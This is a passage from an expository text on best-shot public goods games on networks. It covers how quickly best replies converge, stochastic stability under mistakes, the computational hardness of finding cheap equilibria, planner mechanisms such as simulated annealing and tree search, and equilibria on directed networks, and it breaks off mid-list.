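Hirvonen and colleagues measure time in fair rounds, in which players take turns revising, exactly once each, in any order. Best replies in the best-shot game settle in at most two fair rounds from any starting profile.

After the first round, no two contributors are neighbours. If they were, the one who revised later would have seen the other contributing and chosen 0. In the second round, no contributor has a reason to stop, and anyone without a contributing neighbour starts when their turn comes. In the valley, if all four towns begin with libraries and revise in the order A, B, C, D, only D has one after the first round. In the second round A reopens its library, and no town changes its choice after that.

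Two fair rounds can still take a long time, because a single round can contain a long chain of decisions. On a path of 100 players who all start at 0 and revise from left to right, every odd-numbered player contributes, and the last player's choice depends on a decision made 99 links away. If players act simultaneously and can communicate only with their neighbours, information travels only one link per round.

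The limits are very different in that setting. *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Khoury and Schild announced that, on specially constructed networks, any method of finding a maximal independent set needs a number of rounds at least proportional to log n/log log n, even with unlimited communication between neighbours. This bound nearly matches the log n rounds needed by Luby's algorithm, a well-known randomized method, so no method can be much faster than Luby's on every network.

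Hirvonen and colleagues also show that fast play may miss the extreme equilibria. Local information doesn't distinguish the networks of degree d from the discussion of prices of anarchy from others that lack such equilibria. For large d, a fast procedure that uses only this information therefore has an expected contributor density of at most about (2 ln d)/d on these networks. At d = 100 this is 9 per cent, far below the 50 per cent in the worst equilibrium. An order of play designed with knowledge of the whole network could still lead to the worst equilibrium.

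### When players can adjust their effort gradually

Play can take much longer to settle when players choose how much to contribute. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study players who each want 1 unit of effort and count a neighbour's unit as δ units of their own. If a player's neighbours contribute E in total, the player's best reply is to contribute 1 − δE, or nothing if this is negative. At each step, one randomly chosen player switches to their best reply.

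Near a stable equilibrium, the remaining distance after t steps shrinks like

(1 − (1 + δλ)/n)^t,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the network formed by the players who contribute. It is a negative number that depends on how they are linked. For two neighbours λ is −1, and each time the turn passes from one to the other, their distance from equilibrium is multiplied by δ. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes about 10 such turns if δ is 0.5, but about 690 if δ is 0.99.

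Play can also seem to have settled before it reaches an equilibrium. Take five players in a row, with δ at 0.99. If the middle player gives nothing, the pairs on either side slowly approach an equal split, with each member giving about 0.5025. The middle player's two neighbours then provide the equivalent of 0.995 units, less than the 1 unit the middle player wants. So the middle player eventually starts to contribute, and the whole row moves to an equilibrium where players 1, 3 and 5 give 1 each.

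Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. With five players in a line, this slow convergence occurred in about 21 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. One reshuffle can set off another, and for any δ between about 0.618 and 1, the expected wait for the final set of contributors can be arbitrarily long, depending on the network. The best-shot game has no such delays when players take turns, because a player who starts contributing provides the full amount at once and never has a reason to stop.

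### How far one change spreads

Suppose that, in equilibrium, one player is forced to change their action and everyone then returns to best replies. Boncinelli and Pin, adapting a result of Dall'Asta and colleagues, prove that the resulting changes stay close to that player rather than spreading through the whole network.

If a contributor stops, only that player and their neighbours can change. Some of the neighbours who relied on this contributor alone may start contributing. Their other neighbours are all free riders. Each of these either also relied on the original contributor alone, and so is already in this group, or still has another contributor as a neighbour and has no reason to change.

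The number of contributors can't fall as a result, because either the original contributor resumes or at least one neighbour takes over. If two of the affected neighbours are not linked to each other, both may start contributing, and the number rises.

If a free rider starts contributing, the effects can reach one link further. When A and C have libraries in the valley and B opens one too, A and C may both close theirs. D relied on C, so it then opens a library, although it is two links from B. The new equilibrium has libraries in B and D. No town more than two links from the original change has a reason to switch, even on a path of a thousand towns. A planner can force changes like these to steer play towards a cheaper equilibrium.

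### Two cars or three

Mistakes can have the same effect. Boncinelli and Pin give the example of Ann, Bob, Cindy, Dan and Eve, who live in the same suburb and commute to the city centre. Ann and Eve don't know each other, but both know Bob, Cindy and Dan, who don't know one another. People give lifts only to people they know. In one equilibrium Ann and Eve drive, and in the other Bob, Cindy and Dan do. Everyone gets to work in both, but the second takes three cars instead of two.

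Suppose the only possible mistake is that a driver's car breaks down. If Ann and Eve normally drive and Ann's car fails, Bob, Cindy and Dan can still travel with Eve. They have no reason to take their own cars, so Ann waits until hers is repaired, and the equilibrium survives. The other three may start driving only if Eve's car fails as well. Play leaves the equilibrium in which Bob, Cindy and Dan drive only if all three of their cars fail.

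If each car independently breaks down on 1 day in 100, both cars in the two-car equilibrium fail on the same day about once in 10,000 working days, or 40 years. All three cars in the other equilibrium fail together about once in a million working days, or 4,000 years. If a day when every car fails is equally likely to cause a switch from either equilibrium, the five friends will spend about 99 per cent of their time in the three-car equilibrium in the very long run. The rarer breakdowns are, the closer this share gets to 100 per cent.

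An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time that play spends there stays above zero as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. Foster and Young introduced the idea in 1990, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. In coordination games with two players and two actions, it usually selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose action is the better choice for a player with no idea what the other will do. Here it selects the equilibrium with more cars.

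### Counting mistakes

The same selection occurs on every network if the only mistake is a contributor failing to contribute. For play to move from equilibrium X to equilibrium Y, every contributor in X who doesn't contribute in Y must stop by mistake. A contributor stops by choice only after a neighbour starts, and no neighbour starts while the contributor is active.

These failures are also enough to reach Y. Once they have happened, the remaining contributors all belong to Y, so the missing members of Y have no contributing neighbours. With random delays, there is some chance that exactly these missing members revise next and start contributing.

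The number of mistakes needed to move from equilibrium X to equilibrium Y is the number of contributors in X minus the number who contribute in both. Moving back takes the number of contributors in Y minus that same number. So if Y has two more contributors than X, moving from Y to X takes two more mistakes than moving from X to Y.

With more than two equilibria, play can also move through intermediate ones. Boncinelli and Pin use a method developed by the economist H. Peyton Young to take this into account:

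1. Choose a target equilibrium.
2. Draw one arrow from every other equilibrium, so that following the arrows always leads to the target.
3. Add up the mistakes needed for all the arrows, and find the arrangement with the lowest total.

The stochastically stable equilibria are those with the lowest total number of mistakes. On the ring of six, if the target is the equilibrium where players 1, 3 and 5 contribute, one mistake is enough to reach it from each of the three equilibria with two contributors. Moving from the equilibrium where 2, 4 and 6 contribute to the one where 1 and 4 contribute takes two mistakes, so the total is 5. If the target is the equilibrium where 1 and 4 contribute, the total is 6, because it takes two mistakes to leave each three-contributor equilibrium and one to leave each of the other two-contributor equilibria.

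The difference of 1 comes from the sizes of the two equilibria. If we take any arrangement of arrows leading to X and reverse those on the route from Y to X, all arrows now lead to Y. The total changes by the size of X minus the size of Y, because the sizes of the equilibria in between cancel out. A larger equilibrium therefore always has a lower total. Only the equilibria with the most contributors are stochastically stable, and these are the ones where P is highest. Boncinelli and Pin (2012) report the same result in *Stochastic stability in best shot network games*, the published version of their paper.

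Boncinelli and Pin give an example of a network with 20 players who have four neighbours each. It has 132 equilibria, of which 81 have six contributors and only one has eight. If failures are the only mistakes, play is in the eight-contributor equilibrium almost all of the time in the long run.

### Needless contributions

The result changes completely if the only possible mistake is that a free rider contributes needlessly. Suppose Ann and Eve drive, and Bob forgets his lift and drives too. Ann and Eve may then both leave their cars at home, so Cindy and Dan have to drive. Bob's mistake has moved the group to the three-car equilibrium, and a single mistake by Ann can move it back if Bob, Cindy and Dan then stop driving and Eve starts.

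In general, players can move from any equilibrium X to any other equilibrium Y through a series of equilibria, with one mistake at each step. The mistake is that a player who contributes in Y, but isn't contributing yet, starts to. That player's contributing neighbours then stop. None of those neighbours contributes in Y, so the players who already contribute as they would in Y are unaffected. Whichever equilibrium is the target, the arrangement with the fewest mistakes therefore has one mistake per arrow. The total number of mistakes is the same for every equilibrium, so all of them are stochastically stable.

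Some equilibria can still occur more often than others. On the star with 11 leaves, suppose players revise one at a time in random order, and each free rider is equally likely to contribute by mistake. If the hub contributes, any of the 11 leaves can make this mistake, and the hub then revises before that leaf, and stops contributing, with probability ½. If the leaves contribute, only the hub can make the mistake, and the equilibrium changes only if all 11 leaves revise before the hub does, which has probability 1/12. A switch away from the first equilibrium is therefore 66 times as likely, and the leaves contribute about 98.5 per cent of the time.

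### When both mistakes are possible

Boncinelli and Pin also let contributors fail with probability ε and free riders contribute needlessly with probability ε^m. A needless contribution then counts as m failures. They prove results for two ranges of m:

- If m is at most 1, every equilibrium is stochastically stable.
- If m is at least D, the largest number of neighbours any player has, only the equilibria with the most contributors are.

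The second result holds because one needless contribution can cause at most D contributors to stop, so it is never a likelier way to remove them than D separate failures. When m is between 1 and D, the stable equilibria depend on the network. In the car-sharing example, leaving the two-car equilibrium takes the equivalent of 2 or m failures, whichever is smaller, and leaving the three-car equilibrium takes the equivalent of 3 or m. Both equilibria are stochastically stable if m is at most 2, but only the three-car equilibrium is stable if m is greater than 2.

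Boncinelli and Pin expect failures to be much more common in many real situations, because contributing takes effort and often requires something that can break, such as a car. This is plausible for breakdowns, but the frequency of careless mistakes may depend on how much the player loses by making them. A contributor who stops loses v − c, and a free rider who starts loses c. If the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with this loss, m is c/(v − c). Every equilibrium is then stochastically stable if c is at most half of v. If c is more than two thirds of v, only the larger, three-car equilibrium is stochastically stable, although this is when extra contributions waste the most.

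### Time and error rates

Stochastic stability describes play over an extremely long time when mistakes are extremely rare. In the car-sharing example, even the easier switch takes decades, so the friends will probably stay in whichever equilibrium they reach first. Some switches to more contributors are much faster because they need only one failure. This can happen whenever two unlinked free riders have the same contributor as their only contributing neighbor. On the ring of six, if players 1 and 4 contribute and 4 fails, players 3 and 5 can take over.

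The limit can also mislead when mistakes are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose a needless trip by any one person is always 1,000 times less likely than a breakdown. This ratio stays fixed as both become rarer, so m is 1 and both equilibria are stochastically stable. But if each car breaks down on 1 day in 100, a double breakdown in the two-car equilibrium is still about three times as likely as a needless trip by Bob, Cindy or Dan. Needless trips become the more likely cause of a switch only when breakdowns are much rarer. If each car breaks down on 1 day in 10,000, a needless trip by one of the three is about 30 times as likely as a double breakdown.

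The number of players must also stay fixed while mistakes become rarer. With 10,000 contributors and a failure rate of 1 in 100, about 100 contributors fail in every period, and the network is almost never in an exact equilibrium. Cimini's mean-field calculations give an extreme case where players make both kinds of mistake at the same fixed rate. As the average number of neighbours grows, the share of players who contribute approaches the error rate, because almost everyone has a neighbour who contributes by mistake.

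The count assumes that mistakes are independent. A very cold morning might stop every car in the suburb at once. If that happens more often than two unrelated breakdowns, the number of cars no longer protects the three-car equilibrium, and the two-car equilibrium can also survive in the long run.

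## Finding and reaching an equilibrium with few contributors

Players who take turns soon reach an equilibrium, but it may have far more contributors than another equilibrium on the same network. An equilibrium is easy to find by picking contributors one by one in a single pass through the network. Finding one with the fewest contributors, which has the lowest total cost when all players have equal costs, can be extremely hard. A planner who has found such an equilibrium must still get the players to move to it.

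### Why the cheapest equilibrium is hard to find

Computer scientists call this the minimum independent dominating set problem. It is NP-hard, which roughly means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

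*Approximating Highly Inapproximable Problems on Graphs of Bounded Twin-Width* (2022) adapts a construction by Halldórsson that turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has N statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once, and no fast method is known for it.

For each statement, the network has three players who are all linked to each other. One stands for "true", one for "false", and the third has no other links. For each condition, there are r further players, who are not linked to each other but are each linked to the players who stand for the ways of meeting that condition, for example "A is true", "B is false" and "C is true".

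In equilibrium exactly one player in each of the N trios contributes, because the third player has no neighbours outside the trio. Each condition has r players, who all free ride if the trios' contributors meet the condition and must all contribute otherwise. The total number of contributors is therefore N + r × (number of conditions not met).

With 20 statements and r = 1,000, the smallest equilibrium has 20 contributors if the puzzle has a solution and at least 1,020 if it doesn't. Even a method guaranteed only to come within 50 times the minimum would show whether the puzzle has a solution, because it would find an equilibrium with at most 1,000 contributors whenever there was one.

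Bourgeois, Escoffier and Paschos (2009) recount in *Fast algorithms for min independent dominating set* that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an equilibrium within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest possible number of contributors on every network of n players, for any ε above zero. For a million players and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 250,000. Any equilibrium is within a factor of n, so a fast method can guarantee little more than an arbitrary equilibrium would.

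This result comes from networks in which some players have very many neighbours. If every player has four neighbours, between a fifth and a half of the players contribute in any equilibrium, so no equilibrium has more than 2.5 times as many contributors as another.

### Exact searches

A computer can always find an equilibrium with the fewest contributors if it has enough time. One approach is to list all the equilibria, of which there are at most 3^(n/3) in a network of n players. A better approach is to pick a player with few neighbours and try each of them, including the player, as a contributor. Each time, the search removes the contributor and all their neighbours from the network and continues on what is left.

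Bourgeois and colleagues save time by marking each player once the search has tried that player as a contributor. A marked player can't contribute in later branches but still has to be served, which leaves fewer possibilities to check. The table gives the worst-case growth in running time for this method, for an earlier one from Gaspers and Liedloff's (2010) *A Branch-and-Reduce Algorithm for Finding a Minimum Independent Dominating Set*, and for two simpler searches. Its step counts omit factors that grow more slowly.

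| Search | Growth per additional player | Steps for 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| All action profiles | 2 | 1 × 10^30 |
| All equilibria | 1.4423 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Gaspers and Liedloff | 1.3569 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Bourgeois and colleagues | 1.3413 | 6 × 10^12 |

Accepting an approximate answer saves little time. Another of Bourgeois and colleagues' methods finds an equilibrium with at most about 5.4 times the minimum number of contributors, but it still takes about 2 × 10^11 steps for 100 players. Methods for large networks probably can't be made much faster. *Time-Approximation Trade-offs for Inapproximable Problems* (2015) shows that guaranteeing at most r times the minimum takes roughly 2^(n/r) steps for n players, if logic puzzles like the one above require exponential time.

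### Networks where it is easy

On a tree, a network without cycles, the cheapest equilibrium is easy to find. Choose any player as the root and work inwards from the ends. For each player, record the smallest number of contributors in the branch beyond and including that player in three cases:

- The player contributes.
- The player free rides on someone further out.
- The player has no contributing neighbour further out and needs the next player inwards to contribute.

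The calculation uses the same three possibilities as the cavity method, but keeps minimum numbers of contributors instead of probabilities. In the example where three roads meet at a central town, each road has a near town and a far town. A far town's numbers are 1, impossible and 0. A near town's are 1, 1 and impossible, because the far town has no other neighbor to rely on. If the central town contributes, the total is 1 + 3 = 4. If it free rides on a near town, the total is 3, which is the minimum.

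The method extends to networks with bounded treewidth, which are close to trees in a precise sense. On these networks, it needs a table for each small group of players that separates one part of the network from the rest. In *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, Yang and Wang (2020) use such tables for a large family of games. They give one method for finding an equilibrium and another for finding the highest total payoff, which may not occur in equilibrium.

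The problem is also easy on some networks with many cycles. Suppose employees work shifts around a 24-hour clock, and two employees are neighbours if their shifts overlap. This network is a circular-arc graph, and *On Distance-d Independent Set and other problems in graphs with few minimal separators* (2016) notes that there are fast methods for such graphs. The problem is NP-hard again if the players are straight lines across a circle and two are neighbours when their lines cross.

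### A planner who does not know the network

A planner may not know who is linked to whom, so even an easy network may be impossible to analyse in advance. Dall'Asta and colleagues propose a mechanism for this situation. The planner needs to see only who contributes. Starting from any equilibrium, each round t has four steps:

1. Count the contributors, M.
2. Pick a free rider at random and induce them to contribute, for example with a subsidy.
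3. Let the other players switch to best replies until play settles, and count the contributors again. Call the new number M′.
4. If M′ is below M, keep the new equilibrium. Otherwise keep it with probability t^(−ε(M′ − M)), where ε is a positive constant, and restore the old equilibrium if it is not kept.

The subsidy has to cover c, the amount a free rider loses by contributing, but it can end once the neighbours have stopped contributing, because contributing is then the player's best reply. Restoring the old equilibrium is also a local task, because the changes stay within two links of the chosen player.

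On the ring of six, suppose players 1, 3 and 5 contribute and the planner induces player 2 to contribute as well. Players 1 and 3 then stop, leaving 2 and 5, and the planner keeps this equilibrium because it has fewer contributors. From there, any induced contribution leads back to three contributors. If ε is 0.5, the planner accepts this increase of one with probability 10 per cent in round 100 and 1 per cent in round 10,000. For an increase of two, the probabilities in those rounds are 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. The planner always accepts a new equilibrium with the same number of contributors.

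This is a form of simulated annealing, a general search method that accepts changes for the worse, but less and less often as it runs. Without such changes, the search may be unable to reach an equilibrium with fewer contributors.

### Why targeting hubs can get stuck

Suppose a town H has six neighbours: two smaller towns, P and Q, and four villages. P is also next to two of the villages and to a farm, X. Q is next to the other two villages and to another farm, Y. The farms have no other neighbours.

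Two libraries could serve all nine places if they were in P and Q, which have four neighbours each. A planner who targets hubs would instead start with a library in H, the best-connected place. X and Y would then have to build their own, which makes three libraries.

No single induced contribution reduces the number of libraries below three. If P builds, H and X close their libraries, but the two villages next to Q lose access and each build one, which brings the total to four. The total is also four if Q builds instead. If one of the four villages builds, H closes its library and the other three villages build, for a total of six. To reach the cheapest equilibrium, the planner has to induce either P or Q to build, accept the increase to four libraries, and then induce the other to build.

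Dall'Asta and colleagues tested the mechanism on 50 regular and 50 scale-free networks of 20 players, small enough for a computer to find every equilibrium. About 28 per cent of the equilibria on the regular networks, but only 6 per cent of those on the scale-free networks, were traps like the one above, where no single induced contribution lowers the number of contributors even though an equilibrium with fewer contributors exists.

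The mechanism nevertheless did better on the regular networks, where the traps had almost as few contributors as the equilibrium with the fewest. Traps on the scale-free networks could have many more. Dall'Asta and colleagues think targeting hubs on scale-free networks would probably lead to the same kind of trap.

### Certain success, in infinite time

The mechanism ends in a cheapest equilibrium with probability 1, from any starting point, if ε is small enough and the number of rounds goes to infinity. Dall'Asta and colleagues prove this with a theorem that Geman and Geman published in 1984 in a paper on computer images. A sufficient condition is

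ε < 1/(EΔ),

where E is the number of equilibria and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers of contributors in equilibrium. With a larger ε, the probability of success is still above zero but may be less than 1.

The condition makes the mechanism very slow even on small networks. The library example has nine places and five equilibria, with 2, 3, 4, 4 and 6 contributors, so ε must be below 1/20. With ε at that limit, the planner would still accept an extra contributor half the time after a million rounds, and a tenth of the time after 10^20 rounds. On the 20-player regular network with 128 equilibria, the limit is 1/512, and the acceptance probability falls to one half only after about 10^154 rounds.

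Dall'Asta and colleagues call their result purely theoretical, and in their simulations they set ε between 10 and 1,000 times the limit. They stopped each run after 10,000 rounds without a change, or after 10 million rounds in total. On the regular networks, at least half of the runs found an equilibrium with the fewest possible contributors, even at the highest setting, where the planner almost never accepts an increase after the first few rounds. On the scale-free networks, fast versions were much less accurate.

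Ten thousand rounds is still a lot for people, since playing one round per working day would take 40 years. The mechanism suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as who drives to work, better than decisions about libraries.

A planner could improve on this procedure by recording the equilibrium with the fewest contributors found so far and returning to it at the end. The theorem concerns where play ends up, but play may reach an equilibrium with the fewest possible contributors long before then. The planner would not know, however, that no other equilibrium had fewer. Dall'Asta and colleagues also suggest inferring the network's links from players' responses, so that later choices need not be random.

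### Payments between players

In the algorithm by Levit and colleagues, players who are dissatisfied with an outcome offer their neighbours part of their own payoff to switch actions.

On the ten-player star where the nine leaves contribute at a cost of 0.9 each, the hub would lose 0.9 by contributing, but the leaves could then stop and save 8.1 in total. If each leaf paid the hub slightly more than 0.1 to contribute, everyone would be better off. No leaf would gain by making the whole payment itself, since it would have to pay more than 0.9 to save 0.9. The leaves therefore have to share the payment, and each would prefer the others to pay.

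Levit and colleagues' algorithm can stabilize an outcome with the highest total payoff, as the payments on the double star did. In the version of the game where extra contributing neighbours add value, the algorithm turns any starting outcome into a stable one with at least as high a total payoff. Even with payments, the best outcome is still hard to find, because finding a smallest dominating set is also NP-hard.

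### Tree search and imitation

If a planner knows the whole network, a computer can search for an equilibrium with high total payoffs before anyone changes their action. In 2021, Darvariu and colleagues did this by adding one contributor at a time until everyone was served, so every result was an equilibrium. Before each choice, their program tried out possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in computer Go. It ran 20 trials per player in the network, completing each one at random. It returned most often to choices that had given high total payoffs, but still sampled those it had rarely tried.

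They then trained a neural network to imitate the search's choices, using 1,000 example networks of each size and type. The tests covered networks of 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100 players, with 100 test networks for each size and type:

- In the scale-free networks, each new player linked to two existing ones, with a preference for those who already had many links.
- In the Erdős–Rényi networks, a fifth of all possible links were present.
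- The rewired rings were rings in which each link had a 10 per cent chance of moving to a random player.

The table gives the average payoff per player when v is 1 and everyone's cost is 0.5.

| Method | Scale-free | Erdős–Rényi | Rewired ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies from a random start | 0.691 | 0.866 | 0.779 |
| Random picking | 0.697 | 0.867 | 0.777 |
| Payments between players | 0.757 | 0.889 | 0.791 |
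| Picking hubs first | 0.779 | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.794 | 0.903 | 0.813 |
| Tree search | 0.795 | 0.910 | 0.824 |
| Imitation | 0.795 | 0.908 | 0.828 |

In equilibrium, the average payoff per player is 0.01 higher when 2 per cent fewer of the players contribute. On the scale-free networks, about 61 per cent of players contribute with random picking, 44 per cent with hubs first and 41 per cent with tree search. Picking hubs first is a good rule on these networks, even though it can get stuck. On the rewired rings, where degrees are nearly equal, picking hubs first barely improves on random picking.

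Simulated annealing does almost as well as tree search on the scale-free networks. The gap is larger on the rewired rings, where 37 per cent of players contribute under annealing, 35 per cent under tree search and 34 per cent under imitation. At least a third of players must contribute on an intact ring, so imitation probably came close to the minimum.

Tree search has a larger advantage when costs differ between players. With costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, its average payoff on the rewired rings was 0.876, compared with 0.846 for picking the lowest-cost players first and 0.817 for annealing. Annealing's results were almost the same as with equal costs, which suggests that it still selected for few contributors rather than low-cost ones. On the scale-free networks, picking the lowest-cost players first did worse than picking hubs first (0.727 against 0.779).

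On networks of 15 players, which are small enough to search exhaustively, tree search came close to the true optimum. The imitating program averaged at least 99.5 per cent of tree search's payoff and was about 1,000 times faster on the largest networks. For the larger networks, Darvariu and colleagues compared their methods only with other approximate ones. General-purpose optimization software could probably have solved many of these cases exactly, which would have given a better idea of how much the methods could still improve.

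Darvariu and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies a good equilibrium but not how to get players to move there. A planner could use the chain of induced contributions from the previous section, inducing one intended contributor after another. This takes at most one induced contribution per contributor in the target equilibrium.

### Neutral atoms find the most expensive equilibria

In November 2025, *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* proposed using a quantum computer made of neutral atoms to find equilibria. Each atom represents a player, and lasers can raise it to a high-energy state that stands for contributing. Two nearby atoms can't easily both be in this state, so the distances between atoms determine which players are neighbours.

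The lasers are tuned so that each excited atom lowers the energy of the whole system and each pair of excited neighbours raises it. The energy therefore has the same form as the potential P in the previous section, with the sign reversed. When the system settles into its lowest-energy state, the excited atoms form a maximum independent set. If all players have the same cost of contributing, this equilibrium has the highest total cost.

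Finding the equilibrium with the fewest contributors would require an energy penalty for each unserved player. This penalty is harder to build from forces between pairs of atoms, because whether a player is served depends on all their neighbours at once.

The evidence comes from simulations of the quantum machine on ordinary computers, with 1,000 runs for each of two small networks. One network has five equilibria, and the most frequent result was the only equilibrium with the maximum number of contributors. The other network is well-covered, so its four equilibria all have the same number of contributors, which is both the maximum and the minimum. These four equilibria were the four most frequent results.

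The layout of the atoms also restricts which networks the machine can represent directly. Two atoms are neighbours if they are within a fixed distance of each other, and in a plane an atom can have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. The machine therefore cannot directly represent a star with six or more leaves, although stars have the widest gap between the equilibria with the fewest and the most contributors.

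### Other rules for contributing

In the best-shot game, only finding a particularly good equilibrium is hard, but under many other rules it is hard even to determine whether any equilibrium exists. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which each player either contributes or doesn't, and the good's value to a player never falls as more neighbours contribute. It gives a two-player example with no pure equilibrium, because one player wants to do what the other does and the other wants to do the opposite.

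A single unusual player can make it hard to decide whether an equilibrium exists. One example is a player Z who is added to a best-shot network, linked to everyone, and contributes exactly when at least one but fewer than k neighbours do. Z can't contribute in equilibrium, because all the others would then stop and Z would want to stop too. The others therefore play an ordinary best-shot equilibrium, and Z stays out only if at least k of them contribute. So the enlarged network has an equilibrium exactly when the original has an independent set of k players, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard. Yu and colleagues use a reduction of this kind to prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed equilibrium is easy to check.

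They also tried to prove hardness when all players have the same costs and benefits, but Yang and Wang found a mistake in the proof and wrote a new proof. In the new proof, a player with exactly three contributing neighbours is indifferent, and everyone else prefers not to contribute. The contributors in an equilibrium therefore form a group in which everyone has exactly three neighbours within the group, and deciding whether a network contains such a group is NP-hard.

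This proof relies on players being indifferent, which never happens in the best-shot game when 0 < c < v. *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* avoids indifference by considering rules that always give a single best reply. One hard case is the rule of contributing when exactly one neighbour does. Nobody contributing is always an equilibrium under this rule. A path has another equilibrium only if it has 2, 5, 8 and so on players, and a ring only if its number of players is a multiple of three.

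Gilboa (2023), in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, studies games in which each player contributes when exactly zero or two neighbours do. On a ring, everyone contributing is an equilibrium. But a chain of four triangles, each sharing one player with the next, has no equilibrium.

| A player contributes if | Best replies to 0, 1, 2, … contributing neighbours | Is there an equilibrium with at least one contributor? |
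|---|---|---|
| no neighbour does | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | always, and easy to find |
| at most one neighbour does | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, … | always, and easy to find |
| at least two neighbours do | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … | not always, but easy to decide |
| an even number of neighbours do | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | easy to decide |
| exactly one neighbour does | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … | not always, and NP-complete to decide |
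| none or exactly two neighbours do | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | not always, and NP-complete to decide |

If players contribute when at least two of their neighbours do, a computer can repeatedly remove anyone who has fewer than two neighbours left, and any players who remain can all contribute. The problem is also easy if players contribute when an even number of neighbours do, because this rule becomes a set of linear equations modulo 2. The even-number rule can be written as the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, where each entry shows whether a player contributes (1) or not (0) as the number of contributing neighbours rises from zero. Klimm and Stahlberg point out that the problem becomes NP-complete if every entry after some point is 0, provided at least two 1s come first, although this changes the rule only for players with many contributing neighbours.

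Gilboa proves that the problem is NP-complete for every rule whose list has a finite number of 1s and rises from 0 to 1 at some point. The other rules with a finite number of 1s are the rule of never contributing and the threshold rules, under which a player contributes if fewer than k neighbours do. The best-shot rule is the threshold rule with k = 1. If benefits flow both ways along every link, all threshold rules guarantee an equilibrium that players can reach by revising their choices in turn.

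## When benefits flow one way

In the networks so far, any two neighbours could use each other's goods, but many benefits go in only one direction. A town that treats its sewage improves the water for the next town downstream, but not for the one upstream. In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, Papadimitriou and Peng give the example of a driver who can pick up a colleague living along the route to work, while that colleague would have to drive the wrong way to return the favour.

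We draw an arrow from i to j if i benefits from j's contribution, so on a river the arrows point upstream. (Some papers draw them the other way.) The players that i's arrows point to are i's suppliers, whether or not they contribute. Under the best-shot rule, a player now contributes if and only if none of its suppliers does. A mutual link is a pair of arrows, one in each direction, and the earlier networks are the special case in which every link is mutual.

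Suppose towns A, B, C and D lie along a river, with A furthest upstream. A treatment plant gives clean water to the town that builds it and to the next town downstream. No town is upstream of A, so A builds its own plant. B free rides on A, C builds because B doesn't, and D free rides on C. This is the only pure equilibrium, whereas the valley with libraries had three.

### A ring of three

Suppose P follows Q on a social network, Q follows R, and R follows P. Each can buy a market report and post its findings for their follower to read. If P buys the report, R free rides, so Q, who relies on R, has to buy it. But P can read Q's posts, so P would rather not have bought it. If P doesn't buy the report, R has to, so Q free rides and P wants to buy it. Either way, P wants to switch once the others have chosen their best replies, so there is no pure equilibrium.

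Even when players take turns, their best replies can cycle. If only P contributes at first, Q may start, then P stops, R starts, Q stops, P starts and R stops, which leaves only P contributing again. With mutual links, a player who started contributing never stopped, because no neighbour had a reason to start while that player was contributing. Here R is Q's supplier but gets nothing from Q, so R may start while Q is contributing, and Q then stops.

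The ring does have a mixed equilibrium. Each player has one supplier and will randomize only if that supplier fails to contribute with probability c/v, so everyone contributes with probability 1 − c/v. If the report is worth 10 and costs 6, this probability is 0.4. Each player's expected payoff is 4, and each goes without the information 36 per cent of the time. Two contributors could serve all three players, which would raise the total payoff from 12 to 18. But one of the two would always supply the other, who would then stop contributing.

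### Kernels

A kernel is a set of players such that no member benefits from another member and everyone outside the set benefits from at least one member. If every link is mutual, the kernels are the maximal independent sets.

The kernels are exactly the sets of contributors in pure equilibria. The proof is the same as for maximal independent sets, with suppliers in place of neighbours. A player's best reply is to contribute if no supplier contributes and to free ride if at least one does.

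According to *More on discrete convexity* (2023), Charles Bouton introduced kernels in 1901 for the game of Nim, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the definition to all directed networks in 1944. In Nim, the nodes are positions and the arrows are legal moves. The kernel consists of the positions a player wants to leave for the opponent, because every move the opponent can make from there leads out of the kernel, and the player can then always move back in.

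On a one-way ring, each player does the opposite of their only supplier, so contributors and free riders must alternate. This gives two kernels when the number of players is even and none when it is odd. The ring of six loses the three equilibria with two contributors that it had with mutual links, because each contributor now benefits only one other player.

### What cycles do to equilibria

A directed cycle is a route that follows the arrows back to its starting point without visiting any other player twice. Its length is the number of arrows in it. We can learn a lot about a network's equilibria from the lengths of its cycles.

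| Directed cycles in the network | Number of pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| None | exactly one |
| Only even lengths | at least one |
| Only odd lengths | at most one |
| Both even and odd lengths | none, one or several |

A mutual link is a directed cycle of length two.

Without cycles, we can find the equilibrium by working back from the players who benefit from nobody. There must be at least one such player, because a route along the arrows can't return to an earlier player and so has to end. These players contribute, and anyone who benefits from them free rides. We then remove both groups and repeat on the rest of the network, which also has no cycles. Nobody has a choice at any step, so there is only one equilibrium.

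This equilibrium can be very inefficient. Suppose a city X gets clean water from a village U upstream, and m towns get theirs from X. U has to build a plant, so X free rides and all m towns must build their own. If X built a plant too, none of the towns would need one. The only equilibrium has m + 1 plants and the optimum has two, so the loss can be as large as on a double star. Here the players can't coordinate on a better equilibrium, because there isn't another one.

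Moses Richardson proved that a network without odd cycles always has an equilibrium. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) gives a proof that also shows how to construct one:

1. Find a group whose members can all reach one another along the arrows and have no suppliers outside the group. (It may be a single player.)
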